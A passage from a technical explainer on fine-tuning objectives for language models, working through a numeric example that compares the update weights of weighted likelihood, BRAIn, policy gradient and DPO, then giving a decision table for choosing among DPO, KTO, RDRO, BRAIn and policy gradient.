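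Li used the same model family, prompts, optimiser and code across methods, but the compute and training responses differed. Online reinforcement learning took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's correct solutions, while the preference methods used pairs generated by the model.

### Eight responses, two of them correct

A small calculation shows why very different losses can behave alike. Suppose the reference model writes eight different responses to a problem, and a checker scores two of them 1 and the other six 0. At the start of training, the policy, the sampling policy and the reference model are identical. With $\beta=1$, each method multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$ by a coefficient and sums the results over the eight responses.

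Weighted likelihood weights each response by $\exp(r)$ divided by the group's total, $2e+6=11.44$. That gives $2.718/11.44=0.238$ for a success and $1/11.44=0.087$ for a failure. BRAIn subtracts the policy's own share, $1/8$ for every response, from these weights. Policy gradient subtracts the average reward of 0.25 from each reward and divides by 8. The table also includes DPO averaged over all 12 success-failure pairs, each with a weight of one half.

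| Method | Each success | Each failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted likelihood | 0.238 | 0.087 | 1 |
| BRAIn | 0.113 | −0.038 | 0 |
| Policy gradient, mean baseline | 0.094 | −0.031 | 0 |
| DPO, all 12 pairs | 0.250 | −0.083 | 0 |

BRAIn, policy gradient and DPO all move the model in the same direction, because each gives equal coefficients to equal rewards and its coefficients add to zero. A failure must therefore get minus one third of a success's coefficient. This may partly explain why Lanchantin and colleagues found so little difference between DPO and GRPO on mathematics.

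The methods differ in how much weight they give to each prompt. BRAIn's coefficients are 1.20 times those of policy gradient here, 1.41 times with one success in eight, and 0.69 times with seven successes in eight. As $\beta$ shrinks, this factor approaches one over the success rate, which is MaxRL's weighting. The methods also differ later in training, because with these all-or-nothing labels, only DPO keeps widening the gap.

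Weighted likelihood gives the six wrong answers 52% of the total weight. Its update is BRAIn's plus a term that raises the probability of every sampled response, with a weight of $1/8$ on each. Here that term makes wrong answers more likely at the expense of responses that weren't sampled. If the true success rate is 25%, one group in ten has no successes. In such a group, weighted likelihood still raises the probability of the wrong answers, while the other three methods make no update.

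The example also shows that $\beta=1$ optimises rewards of 0 and 1 only weakly. If the reference model succeeds 25% of the time, $\pi^*$ succeeds only 48% of the time. Reaching 95% requires a $\beta$ of about 0.25.

### A decision procedure

The table gives a starting point for four common situations.

| Available | Objective | Weight | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs only | DPO, or regression on a reward model's score gaps | None | Held-out accuracy of a reward model against the implicit reward |
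| Unpaired good and bad labels | KTO, or RDRO if the reference model wrote the responses | For KTO, class weights that balance the pools; for RDRO, the share of good responses | Whether source or length predicts the label |
| Reward model, costly sampling | BRAIn's update on stored groups | $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the group total, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\mu$ inside if $\mu$ isn't the reference model | Effective sample size, and the share of groups with no good response |
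| Reward model or checker, cheap sampling | Policy gradient with a mean baseline, or DPO on fresh pairs | $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ for policy gradient after the first update | Share of prompts whose responses get different scores |

For a fixed set of preference pairs, DPO is the simplest choice and needs no importance weight, whoever wrote the responses. Regression is better if a separate reward model is clearly more accurate on held-out pairs. A developer who can also generate responses should consider labelling new ones with the reward model, since Swamy and colleagues found the gain from doing this. If the dataset's responses usually beat the policy's own, it makes sense to train on the dataset first.

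KTO and RDRO can both use unpaired responses labelled good or bad, but they will learn any difference between the two groups. If one model wrote most of the good responses and another wrote most of the bad ones, the policy may learn to imitate the first model's style. RDRO has a well-defined target, which KTO lacks, but RDRO's theory assumes that the reference model wrote the responses.

When sampling takes a lot of compute, the developer can generate groups of responses once, store them, and still use the size of each reward gap in training. Eight responses per prompt is a reasonable group size to try first, since Pandey and colleagues saw little gain beyond that. The results of Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that refreshing the groups a few times, if compute allows, can recover much of the benefit of fully online training. If the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\mu$ then proves too noisy, the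 developer can use GVPO's regression loss, which doesn't need it.

When sampling takes little compute, policy gradient can use the policy's own samples without a target weight. The KL penalty belongs in the reward as $k_1$ or in the loss as $k_2$. Prompts whose responses all get the same score provide no reward signal. With eight samples per prompt, 90% of groups have mixed results if the success rate is 25%, but only 8% do if it is 1%. When mixed groups are rare because the problems are too hard, the developer can use easier prompts, sample larger groups, or first train the policy on a stronger model's answers.

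The rewards should also cover every ability the developer wants to keep. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat, the Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3.
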